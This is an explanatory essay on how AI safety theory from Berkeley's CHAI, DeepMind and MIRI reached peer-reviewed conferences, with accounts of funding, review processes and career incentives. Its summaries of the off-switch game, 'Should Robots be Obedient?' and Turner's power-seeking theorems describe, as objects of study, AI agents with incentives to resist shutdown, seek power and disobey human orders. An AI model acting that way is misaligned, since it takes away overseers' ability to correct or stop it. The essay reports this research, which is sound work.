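# How Senior Academics, Career Incentives and Research Laboratories Helped AI Safety Theory into Peer-Reviewed Venues

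## The papers, the venues and the three kinds of institution

AI safety theory is mathematical or conceptual work on how to build advanced AI systems that act as people intend. Researchers have pursued it in universities, company laboratories and small nonprofits. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which choose papers by peer review. From 2016 on, the most selective of these conferences accepted some safety theory, but much of it appeared elsewhere.

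The best-known success came from Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model that researchers now call an assistance game. It appeared as a poster at NIPS 2016, the machine learning conference since renamed NeurIPS. Five years later, a team from DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Oxford and Toronto had a similar success with causal diagrams. Their paper, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), is in the proceedings of AAAI 2021, a large general AI conference, under philosophy and ethics of AI.

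The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, has a different record. It publishes a list of its papers and where each appeared. Of the twelve items under 2016, two went to UAI, a respected conference on reasoning under uncertainty, and two more later appeared in logic journals. The other eight are workshop papers, preprints and MIRI's own technical reports. Other years also include exceptions, such as a NeurIPS paper in 2018 and one in *The Journal of Philosophy*, but the overall pattern is similar. The list omits work that MIRI's researchers posted only on online forums. It also omits rejections, so MIRI may have fewer acceptances partly because it submitted fewer papers.

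The comparison is historical. MIRI's listed papers from 2024 and 2025 are about governance, and its leaders wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research.

### Three bodies of theory

In an assistance game, a machine serves a person's goals without knowing them at first. The original version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game for a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with staples and paperclips. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, judging what she wants only from the two she made. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she considered only the value of her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02.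 A robot that inferred from this that she preferred staples would then make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by choosing items that show the robot her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a single decision-maker with incomplete information.

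Causal incentive analysis starts from a diagram of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the agent's decision, its measure of success and everything else that matters, and its arrows stand for causes and for what the agent can observe. Researchers use the diagram to work out what an agent that does well in the problem has reason to learn or to influence. Everitt and colleagues give the made-up example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the grades, and gender affects nothing. The predictor therefore has reason to use the school but not gender. Its predictions also shift with race, even though race is not an input. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive. After the arrows from observations that carry no useful information are deleted, a response incentive on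 race is possible if and only if a path of arrows still leads from race to the decision. If the predictor can't observe the high school, there is no such path. The same method covers a recommendation system that can raise its clicks by changing its users' opinions.

Agent foundations is MIRI's programme of theory about idealized reasoners. Much of it concerns logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that calculation would settle. For example, someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi might reasonably put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%. Standard probability theory rules out that answer, because if the claim is true it follows from arithmetic, and a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a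 statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Their criterion for good reasoning is, very roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits at those prices. They give an algorithm that meets this criterion, but they call it impractical.

The programme's other themes, self-reference and decision theory, meet in an example from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose such a proof exists. Then the agent takes the $5, so "the agent takes the $10" is false, and in logic a false premise implies anything, including that the $10 would have paid nothing. Although this reasoning looks circular, a result in logic called Löb's theorem makes it into a valid proof, and an agent that searches for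 long enough always takes the $5. The example matters because nobody has a satisfactory account of how a reasoner that can predict its own behaviour should think about the options it will not take.

MIRI and Berkeley also both worked on how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. In 2015, the best that Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI could get was an agent indifferent to being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modelled the problem as an assistance game, in which a robot is unsure whether its plan is good for the human. A rational human vetoes only bad plans, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch enabled. The MIRI paper went to a workshop at AAAI, while the Berkeley paper went to the main programme of IJCAI, another large general AI conference, in 2017. Subject alone therefore does not explain what separated the two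 groups.

### How an AI conference picks its papers

The conference review process is large and fast. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports 2,425 submissions, 3,242 active referees and 100 area chairs, who each oversaw 20 to 30 papers. According to *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022), AAAI 2021 received more than 9,000 submissions, used nearly 10,000 reviewers and had about three months between submission and decision.

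Authors submit a short paper by a fixed date. The page limit, excluding references, was nine at UAI 2016, six at IJCAI 2017 and seven at AAAI 2021. IJCAI did not accept supplementary material, and UAI's referees could ignore it. The format suits some work better than other work. The CIRL paper keeps its proofs in a supplement. *Logical Induction* runs to more than 120 pages with its appendices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) later shortened it into *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* for TARK, a smaller conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge.

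Referees and area chairs then bid for the submissions they want to handle. Software combines the bids with a measure of how closely each paper resembles the referee's own publications. Bids are scarce. Shah and colleagues found that 1,090 papers at NIPS 2016 received no positive bid from any area chair, and 278 received at most two from referees. A paper on a topic with few specialists is presumably more likely to be assigned to people who would not have chosen it, but the bidding figures do not show whether this is true of safety theory.

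Most papers submitted to NIPS 2016 went to six referees, roughly a third of whom were doctoral students. They scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity, with 3 meaning the top 30% of submissions. Authors could reply to the reviews, but their replies changed the scores very little. Area chairs, working in pairs, made the decisions and took the hard cases to the program chairs. The conference accepted 568 papers, or 23%. IJCAI accepted 660 of 2,540 submissions in 2017, about 26%, and AAAI accepted 1,692 of 7,911 in 2021, about 21%, according to Amii, a Canadian AI institute.

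AAAI 2021 reviewed papers in two phases. Each paper first had two referees and was rejected if both were confident that it should be. This eliminated 2,615 papers, 37% of those in the first phase, and the rest went to additional referees. Leyton-Brown and colleagues, who ran the process, estimate that only 2.9% of the early rejects would have been accepted with a full set of reviews. AAAI's software also kept referees from reviewing papers by recent co-authors or by people it classified as their former supervisors. AAAI still used two phases for its 2026 conference, but added an AI-generated review to the two human ones.

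Review decisions are noisy for papers near the acceptance threshold. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS had two independent committees review some of the same papers. The committees agreed about the strongest and weakest papers but disagreed about many in between. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence about a paper's quality, and even weaker evidence about the institution behind it.

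Most conferences also host workshops, which are smaller, more specialised and easier to enter than the main programme. A NIPS 2016 workshop on machine learning in health care invited four-page abstracts and allowed work that was under review or recently published elsewhere (*Call for Papers*). IJCAI did not count a workshop paper as a prior publication, so authors could present early work at a workshop and submit the full version later. A workshop paper brings less credit, but established researchers write them too. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, picked out six papers relevant to long-term safety, two from the main conference and four from workshops. One of the workshop papers was by Russell and two of his Berkeley colleagues.

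The four conferences that matter most here all used double-blind review, in which referees are not told who wrote a paper. Shah and colleagues describe the policy at NIPS 2016, UAI's *Submission Instructions* set it out for 2016, and IJCAI did the same for 2017. The AAAI 2021 rule is in the call for papers, which is reproduced in *AAAI 2021*, an entry in the conference database ConfIDent. Referees could therefore favour Russell or DeepMind only if they worked out whose paper they were reading.

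The people judging a paper could sometimes tell who had written it. At NIPS 2016, referees could not see the authors' names, but the area chairs, who made the decisions, could. Preprints could also reveal who wrote a paper. *Agent Incentives* combines material from two earlier preprints. One of them, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), had been online since February 2019, well before submissions to AAAI 2021 closed in September 2020. Its front page carried its authors' names and the word DeepMind. A referee who knew the topic might well have recognised the work, and one who searched for it would have found it quickly.

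### What each kind of institution rewards

Papers at recognised venues count towards the degrees, jobs, promotions and grants that a university group depends on. The pressure to publish is strongest on doctoral students, who will soon be looking for work, and a supervisor's standing rises with that of their students. The 2016 CIRL paper lists Berkeley's computer science department as the address for all four authors, and Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley the same year.

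An industrial laboratory pays salaries whether or not a paper is accepted. Its owners want useful technology and a reputation that attracts good researchers. Publishing helps the reputation but can conflict with the aim of producing useful technology. Papers help researchers keep the option of moving to other employers. Laboratories and universities also share researchers and collaborate on papers. *Agent Incentives* had five authors, including one at Oxford and another affiliated with both Toronto and DeepMind. FHI, the Oxford institute where Ryan Carey worked, says that he and DeepMind's Tom Everitt founded a working group in late 2020, and reports four papers in major AI conferences and journals since then.

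A donor-funded nonprofit depends on people who give because they care about its mission. These donors may take accepted papers as a sign of quality or trust their own judgement of the work. Nobody at MIRI needed a paper to graduate or get tenure, and MIRI could issue a technical report whenever it had something to report. Funding alone does not clearly distinguish MIRI from Berkeley, since Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) backed both MIRI and Berkeley's CHAI.

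### Four explanations

The sponsorship explanation is that assistance games got into peer-reviewed venues because an established academic gave the topic his supervision, money, colleagues and reputation. The incentives explanation emphasizes students and laboratory researchers, who needed papers and therefore shaped their work to fit the venues and kept submitting it. MIRI's defenders say the institute has few conference papers because it deliberately kept free of those incentives so that its researchers could choose problems for their importance. The last explanation is that the work itself differed. The Berkeley and DeepMind work used formalisms that referees knew and gave results they could check, whereas agent foundations posed unfamiliar questions with no agreed standard for an answer.

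These explanations are partly compatible, since freedom from incentives at MIRI and pressure to publish at Berkeley could both have played a part. Double-blind review can stop a referee from deferring to a famous name, but a sponsor can still help a paper through advice, introductions and careful editing before submission.

The larger difficulty is that these advantages occurred together. Russell was the senior figure on the CIRL paper, and he had also helped to invent inverse reinforcement learning, the formalism that it extends. His co-author Pieter Abbeel had done early work on that formalism too. In 2017, when the off-switch paper appeared at IJCAI, Russell gave a keynote there titled "Provably beneficial AI". The CIRL paper had a senior sponsor, authors with reason to publish and a model that referees would recognise, and we cannot test how it would have fared in 2016 without one of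 these. *Agent Incentives* had similar advantages. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was one of its authors, and its diagrams come from a decades-old literature on decision analysis.

A few cases partly separate these factors. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, about agents that learn to predict one another, had two MIRI researchers among its three authors and passed double-blind review at UAI 2016. Carey appears on both sides of the comparison. MIRI lists his critique of CIRL, which he presented at a specialist conference on AI and ethics, and three years later he was a joint first author of *Agent Incentives*. Even his case is an imperfect test, because his colleagues and his subject changed at about the same time.

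## Senior sponsorship: Stuart Russell and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Sponsorship is the best-documented explanation. Russell's main funder published its reasons for backing him, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the doctoral student who was first author on the CIRL and off-switch papers, has told interviewers how he came to write them. In the mid-2010s, catastrophic risk was close to a taboo subject among AI researchers. Russell, one of the most eminent of them, spoke about it in public, worked on it with a student who had started out in robotics, and wrote papers with two colleagues from established parts of the field. By the end of 2017, the group had published papers at NIPS and IJCAI, including one on a problem that MIRI had presented only at a workshop.

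### Russell's standing and his reasons

Russell is best known for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it, according to CHAI's *Our People*. He has chaired Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, and he is a fellow of AAAI, the society that runs the AAAI conference. He had less to lose than almost anyone by taking up an unpopular topic, and many of the referees who would judge work on it had presumably learned AI from his book.

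Russell's interest came long before the funding. In *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, an account of a public lecture in Cambridge, Chace traces it back more than 20 years and notes that the last chapter of the 1994 textbook was called "What if we succeed?" Russell gives his answer in *Stuart Russell*, a short profile published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He argues that people have power over other species because of their intelligence, so if they build machines more intelligent than themselves, they will have to find a way to keep power over those machines forever. He has also recalled when it struck him that the purpose of AI was, in some sense, the overall quality of human experience. A machine with that purpose has to keep learning what people want, so it can't start out certain of its objective, an idea that assistance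 games formalize.

The Cambridge lecture was well timed. Krakovna (2015) reported in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* that the news media had been full of warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates in the preceding months, and that some mainstream AI researchers dismissed them. Russell was harder to dismiss because, unlike those three, he was an AI researcher. The publicity may have made the topic more respectable even without him, but it can't explain why the Berkeley papers got into conferences where MIRI's mostly did not appear, because both groups were working amid the same publicity.

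### The 2016 grant and its renewal

Berkeley announced the centre on 29 August 2016, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, whose *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, with Russell in charge and seven other academics as co-investigators and collaborators. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan (computer science) and Tom Griffiths (psychology) were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Possible research topics ranged from inferring human values from text and video to conceptual questions, such as how to trade off one person's values against another's.

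Open Philanthropy said it wanted the centre to help build a field. It expected the centre to make it easier for newcomers to learn about AI safety and perhaps choose it as a career, and to let existing researchers spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Russell had a good reputation throughout the field, and he seemed to Open Philanthropy more focused on the risks it cared about than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic" it knew of. This means that in 2016 the funder could see only one person of his rank to sponsor, and it is hard to estimate the effect of senior sponsors in general from a single case.

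The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, but Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later. For his own and his students' research, he also had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of that was already committed or soon would be. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because the competition was so stiff. It knew of nobody else likely to give the centre substantial funding soon.

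Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have "a reasonably good reputation in the field" according to at least one of the funder's technical advisers. It has not added an outcome to the grant page. The spending condition was demanding, since $2 million is nearly twice the grant's annual average and the centre would have needed other donors to reach it. The reputation condition was easier, because one adviser's good opinion was enough. Neither condition concerned papers, so even a published outcome would be little evidence of whether the centre had made safety theory more acceptable to referees.

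Open Philanthropy gave better evidence of its own opinion in 2021, when it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, a figure it updated in April 2024, so that CHAI could expand its research and student training. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than double the annual rate of the first grant. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given CHAI a total of more than $17.1 million, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds about $120,000. All three funders give money to reduce long-term risks. CHAI didn't hold its first government-funded workshop until October 2022, with NSF money. Russell's standing attracted a lot of funding, but mostly from donors who already believed in the cause, so the funding is weaker evidence that he had persuaded the rest of the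 field.

CHAI is still active. It invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop in June 2026, and the call for posters in *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) included assistance games alongside language-model safety, interpretability and governance. Its finances are harder to follow. A five-year grant from 2021 would run out around 2026, and as of December 2026 the latest annual report on CHAI's website covers the year to spring 2023.

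### What Russell supplied

As a senior sponsor, Russell put his well-known name on papers, supervised the people writing them, brought in co-authors from established fields, found money for students, and made it safe to treat AI safety as a serious topic. Some of these efforts did more than others to get papers accepted.

Russell's name was on both the CIRL paper and the off-switch paper, but double-blind review hid it from the referees, if not from the area chairs at NIPS. It had a more obvious influence on Open Philanthropy and the press, though their support would not have rescued a paper that referees disliked. Open Philanthropy later paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote his book *Human Compatible*. In *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, Carmichael wrote that Berkeley had joined a growing list of "reputable institutions" working on the danger.

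There is better evidence for supervision. Hadfield-Menell began his doctorate in robotics. In Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), he recalled that near the end of his first year his adviser returned from a sabbatical and started talking about existential risk and how to give AI systems the right objectives. He made this his main research about a year later and had worked on it for roughly three years by the time of the interview, so these conversations began in about 2014. In Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), he said the adviser had suggested that they change research direction entirely. He had three advisers and names none of them at this point in the interview, but he says that he and Russell started on the problem together.

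They started by criticizing standard theory. AI researchers usually model decisions over time as a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions that move between them, and a reward function that scores the results. The reward function comes from outside the model, so the mathematics can't represent a designer's mistake in writing it. Hadfield-Menell called this a bug in the theory. He and Russell wanted the smallest change that would fix it, so they added the human as a second player, which produced CIRL. This is the clearest case of a sponsor changing the outcome, because by his own account Hadfield-Menell might otherwise have kept working on robots. But Russell influenced the student's choice of question and how he set it up two years before any referee saw the paper, which then had to pass review on its own merits.

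The co-authors were well suited to the subject. Abbeel had built algorithms that learn a task from an expert's demonstrations and used them to make helicopters perform aerobatics. Dragan works on robots that take account of how people around them will react. CIRL needs both kinds of expertise, since the robot infers a reward from the human's behaviour while the human chooses her behaviour knowing that the robot will learn from it. Both were Hadfield-Menell's advisers, so they were involved in the work for years. The more distant names on the grant seem to have contributed less to the papers. In *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, Russell (2023) lists no publications by the four investigators from Cornell and Michigan for the following twelve months. That is only one year, and they may have helped in other ways, such as advising students or speaking up for the centre.

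Money mattered least to the first paper. The Future of Life Institute's $340,000 supported Russell's early safety research and his students, and one stated purpose of the 2021 renewal was to train students. But Hadfield-Menell held an NSF Graduate Research Fellowship and was a Berkeley Fellow, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. Such awards pay students directly, so he probably depended less on his supervisor's grants than students without fellowships did.

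Permission is the hardest of these to measure, and possibly the most important. The best evidence again comes from Hadfield-Menell, in a 2021 podcast with Daniel Filan, another of Russell's students. He said that in 2015 AI researchers knew very little about safety and existential risk. He thought the topic had since become less taboo, arguably because of the off-switch paper and others like it. When Russell talked to AI researchers about existential risk, people kept objecting that anyone could simply turn a dangerous machine off, and the paper was partly a reply to them. The group wanted to show, in mathematics that AI researchers would accept, that a robot with a task to finish has an incentive to stop people from switching it off.

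When asked whether the paper had convinced the critics it was written to answer, Hadfield-Menell said "Not really". He thought that many of them had been afraid of losing research funding, as the field had after the hype of the 1980s, and that they had since moved on to other disputes. One critic, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, answered with a long blog post. The paper had still passed peer review at IJCAI. Referees can find a paper's theorems correct and interesting without sharing the concerns behind it, which may be why Russell's group could publish on a topic that many of their colleagues still disliked.

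Another remark in the same interview counts against the sponsorship explanation. Filan asked about limits on how well people can deliberately communicate their goals to an AI system, which he had not found discussed in the CIRL paper. Hadfield-Menell replied that this was part of the motivation, and "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015". If he is right, even a paper co-written by Russell had to leave out some of its motivation. A sponsor could make it safe to work on the problem, but the authors still had to present it in terms that referees would accept. Hadfield-Menell was speaking about six years later, to a friend from the same group, so he may have overstated how hostile referees were.

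### What the dates allow

The CIRL paper appeared online in June 2016, more than two months before Berkeley announced the centre, so it grew out of Russell's existing group rather than CHAI. That group had been thinking about the problem since about 2014, and the Future of Life Institute was already funding some of the work. When the centre opened, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quoted Russell as saying that work under this earlier funding was "already leading to some surprising new ideas" and that he now hoped to find PhD students and postdocs. Conn gave CIRL as an example of that work. If anything, early results like this one helped the centre get started, although Open Philanthropy's published reasons for supporting it concern Russell's commitment and reputation and do not mention the paper.

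*The Off-Switch Game* went online on 24 November 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. That was twelve weeks after the launch, and the authors were the same four people. A new grant does not usually lead to a paper so quickly. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the group had been inspired by the earlier paper by Soares and colleagues at MIRI and had tried to translate some of its ideas into an assistance game.

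The translation changed the problem by adding a human the agent can learn from. The MIRI model has no such human, and its agent has nothing more to find out about its own goals, so indifference was the best its designers could get. In the Berkeley model, the human's decision to press the switch is evidence about the plan. The group with the senior sponsor got into a main conference, but it also had a more encouraging result in a more familiar framework. Even this comparison, the closest in the record, does not separate the effect of Russell's help from that of the change in the mathematics.

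CHAI has a better claim to some of the later papers. The off-switch model left new students plenty to work on, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 2 on average. Letting a perfectly rational human decide is worth 6, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad. If she chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, asking her is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot does better to ignore her if she is wrong more than 40% of the time. Now suppose the robot learns more about her and becomes 90% sure the plan is good. Going ahead is then worth 8 and asking is worth 9 − 10*e*. The robot has less reason to obey as it learns more, and should now ignore anyone who is wrong more than 10% of the time.

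*Should Robots be Obedient?*, which Smitha Milli wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell in May 2017, compares a robot that always obeys with one that weighs up each order. The second robot does better as long as its model of human preferences is right. But when the model leaves out things people care about, that robot can become confident and wrong, and may disobey from the first round. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this is the case for building in plain obedience, at least for a long initial period.

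*Inverse Reward Design*, by the same four authors and Abbeel, followed at NIPS in December 2017. The robot in this paper treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what its designer wanted in the places where she tested it. If she tested it on dirt and grass and it then meets lava, it should not trust what the reward function says about lava, because that part could not have affected its behaviour in the tests. A cautious robot therefore goes around. Dhruv Malik and Malayandi Palaniappan later worked with Hadfield-Menell on a paper at ICML, another leading machine learning conference, that gave an efficient algorithm for solving CIRL games. These papers brought in new authors after the centre opened, as Open Philanthropy had hoped. But Hadfield-Menell was an author on all of them, and Russell's group might well have written several of them without a centre.

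It is easier to credit the centre for bringing in new people who then worked on their own questions. Adam Gleave, for example, was a CHAI doctoral student from 2017 to 2023. Russell reported that in the year from May 2022 to April 2023, CHAI's student researchers were publishing 32 papers and the centre had added three postdocs and two graduate students. Four students finished their doctorates and went to DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon, a Berkeley postdoc and FAR.ai, a new safety research organisation. But much of that output is not safety theory. The five ICML papers under Russell's own name include one on an attack that beats superhuman Go programs and one on how recommender systems shift their users' preferences. Another, by Joar Skalse, Gleave, Russell and two others, is clearly safety theory and analyses how far data can determine a reward function. The total is therefore a poor measure of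 what referees thought of safety theory, though it is a fair measure of the centre's productivity.

Andrew Critch's career is the closest thing to a test of what Russell's backing could do for someone from MIRI. Critch was a research fellow there, took leave to help launch CHAI, and in March 2018 became the centre's first research scientist. He was still interested in logical uncertainty. In 2022 he published a paper at ICML with Russell and three others. It proves that when members of a team share a goal and all follow the same strategy, and no small change to that common strategy would help, no member can do better by deviating alone. This is ordinary game theory, which ICML referees know how to check. Critch had changed his sponsor, his colleagues and, for this paper, his subject, so his success does not show that Russell could have got agent foundations into the same conference.

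## Publication incentives: doctoral students and DeepMind researchers

The incentives explanation is that safety theory reaches peer-reviewed venues when somebody's career depends on getting it there. The evidence comes from doctoral students and from researchers at laboratories that wanted papers, who are much more common than researchers with a sponsor of Russell's rank. Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student when he wrote the CIRL paper, but he also had Russell's support, so his case doesn't show whether sponsorship or incentives mattered. Alex Turner, who proved a theorem about power-seeking as a student at Oregon State University and got it into NeurIPS, is a more useful case. The other main evidence is the causal incentives papers from DeepMind and its partners. DeepMind has since made publishing harder, which offers a rough test of the explanation.

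### From a reward to an acceptance

If two groups do equally good work but only one gains anything from an acceptance, that group will submit more of what it writes. Its members will also choose problems with the format in mind, preferring a question that one theorem can settle in nine pages to one that takes 120 pages or may never have a definite answer. The second kind is a risk for someone who will be applying for jobs in two years. When referees complain that a definition is unclear or that the paper needs an experiment, the authors will usually make the change, because the next referees may well say the same. If a conference rejects the paper, they will submit it to another.

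Resubmission alone can greatly increase a paper's chance of acceptance. If each attempt has a 25% chance, which is close to the acceptance rates at NIPS 2016, IJCAI 2017 and AAAI 2021, and the attempts are independent, four attempts would all fail about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). A paper submitted up to four times would therefore get in about 68% of the time. AAAI, ICML and NeurIPS have had their deadlines in late summer, winter and spring, so four attempts take about a year.

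In practice, the outcomes of repeated submissions are correlated, because a weak paper tends to be rejected everywhere, as it was by both committees at NIPS in 2014. Suppose half of a group's papers have a 45% chance of acceptance on each attempt and the other half have a 5% chance. The average on the first attempt is still 25%. After four attempts, 91% of the better half and 19% of the worse half have been accepted, or 55% overall. Resubmitting still more than doubles the number of acceptances, but most of the additional acceptances are papers that referees disagree about.

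Suppose two groups each write 12 papers, and every submission has a 25% chance of acceptance. The first group submits all 12, up to four times each, and gets about eight accepted. The second submits only four, once each, and gets one accepted. Anyone who saw only the publication lists would conclude that referees much preferred the first group's work. Since MIRI's list leaves out its rejections, differences in how often the groups submitted could explain much of the gap between MIRI and Berkeley or very little of it.

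Researchers who need papers may submit more often, which raises the count without changing the work. They may also choose tractable problems and rewrite for referees, which does change the work, so the incentives explanation partly overlaps with the explanation that the work itself differed. If Berkeley's students wrote about Markov decision processes because they needed papers, both explanations are true, and the incentive came first. But they may just have liked the subject. People who enjoy writing conference papers are more likely to start a doctorate, so some of the link between institutions and papers must come from who joins them.

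### What a paper is worth to a doctoral student

Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) explains 27 grants by a donor fund that supports work on long-term risks. Adam Gleave, the CHAI doctoral student, was one of the fund's managers. He wrote that a student's track record during a PhD heavily influences later job opportunities, and that the effect can be hard to undo, especially for faculty posts. This is one person's judgement, but it influenced his view of a grant. He was willing to top up the income of an Oxford student on £15,000 a year partly because he thought more output now would lead to better jobs later.

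Gleave also considered the publication record of another applicant, Adam Shimi, who wanted a year's funding to move from distributed computing into AI safety. He counted it in Shimi's favour that his earlier papers had all appeared at reasonable conferences, one of them a leading venue in the field, and against him that they had only six citations. Gleave said he did not know distributed computing well enough to judge the papers himself, and he relied mainly on Shimi's more recent writing about AI. So even the manager of a fund with no stake in academic prestige took some notice of venues when he could not assess the work. Members of a university hiring committee are presumably in that position more often, since most of them work on something else.

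The same report has examples of incentives steering what people work on. Gleave found good surveys and explanations of existing research useful, but thought that both universities and the big company laboratories under-rewarded them. He had also advised prospective doctoral students to put the quality of the programme ahead of the freedom to pursue topics they considered important. He stood by that advice, though one reason for funding a new safety laboratory at Cambridge was to spare students that choice. A student who follows the advice may spend years on something other than safety, and Gleave noted that research directions tend to persist.

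Doctoral students face less pressure to publish from the degree itself than from the academic job market. Universities rarely throw out students who make slow progress, some supervisors let students work on almost anything, and a small panel, which the student often helps to choose, decides whether the thesis is good enough. Students who don't want an academic career can therefore ignore much of the pressure to publish, so the incentives explanation applies mainly to those who want to keep that option open.

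### Turner's theorem about power

Turner began his doctorate in 2016 and came to safety partway through. At that point he was not putting his job prospects first. He has written that he would rather have been expelled than miss an internship at CHAI in 2018, and that, without knowing where the funding would come from, he found a new supervisor who would let him work on safety. This was Prasad Tadepalli, an established AI researcher but not a public figure like Russell. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner $30,000 towards what it called a "Limited Agent Foundations" thesis, a phrase that links his early plans to MIRI's programme. It gave him another $30,000 in 2021.

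His first safety paper, with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, was about side effects. The agent gets a simple goal, such as reaching a square on a grid, and is penalised for changing its ability to achieve other goals, which the researchers generate at random. In one test, the agent can take a short route that pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, or a slightly longer route around the box. Pushing the box would put many of the random goals out of reach, so the penalty favours the longer route. Turner told Filan (2021) that when he wrote the paper in 2019 he could not explain formally why protecting random goals should also protect the things people care about, and he wrote his next paper to find out.

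That paper became the first formal theory of what optimal agents tend to do across many possible goals. People who worry about AI had long argued that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since a machine that is off can't achieve anything. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into theorems about Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

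POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. Later rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step, and the fraction at the front converts the total into a kind of average per step.

A made-up example shows how the definition works. A robot can let someone shut it down permanently, or it can go to a hallway and then settle permanently in one of three rooms. Each of these four final states has a random reward between 0 and 1. Being off gives the robot an average reward of 0.5 per step. From the hallway it can pick the best of the three rooms, which averages 0.75, so the hallway has more power. If the robot cares only about its long-run average reward, it should avoid shutdown under three-quarters of reward functions, because each of the four final states is equally likely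 to be the best.

The paper's proof does not require random rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the three rooms produces a function that makes that room best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. Turner and his co-authors show that this kind of symmetry exists in many environments where somebody can shut the agent down or destroy it. A sceptic can still object that engineers do not choose reward functions by shuffling them, and that training may not produce an optimal agent.

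As with the off switch, a MIRI workshop paper preceded a conference paper from a university. In 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares presented a model of the argument that Turner later formalized at an AAAI workshop. In their toy universe, an agent generally takes resources even from regions it doesn't care about. Turner knew of only one earlier attempt to formalize the argument, which was in a toy setting. His own paper used Markov decision processes and had more general results than MIRI's. It was accepted to the main programme at NeurIPS and chosen for a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers.

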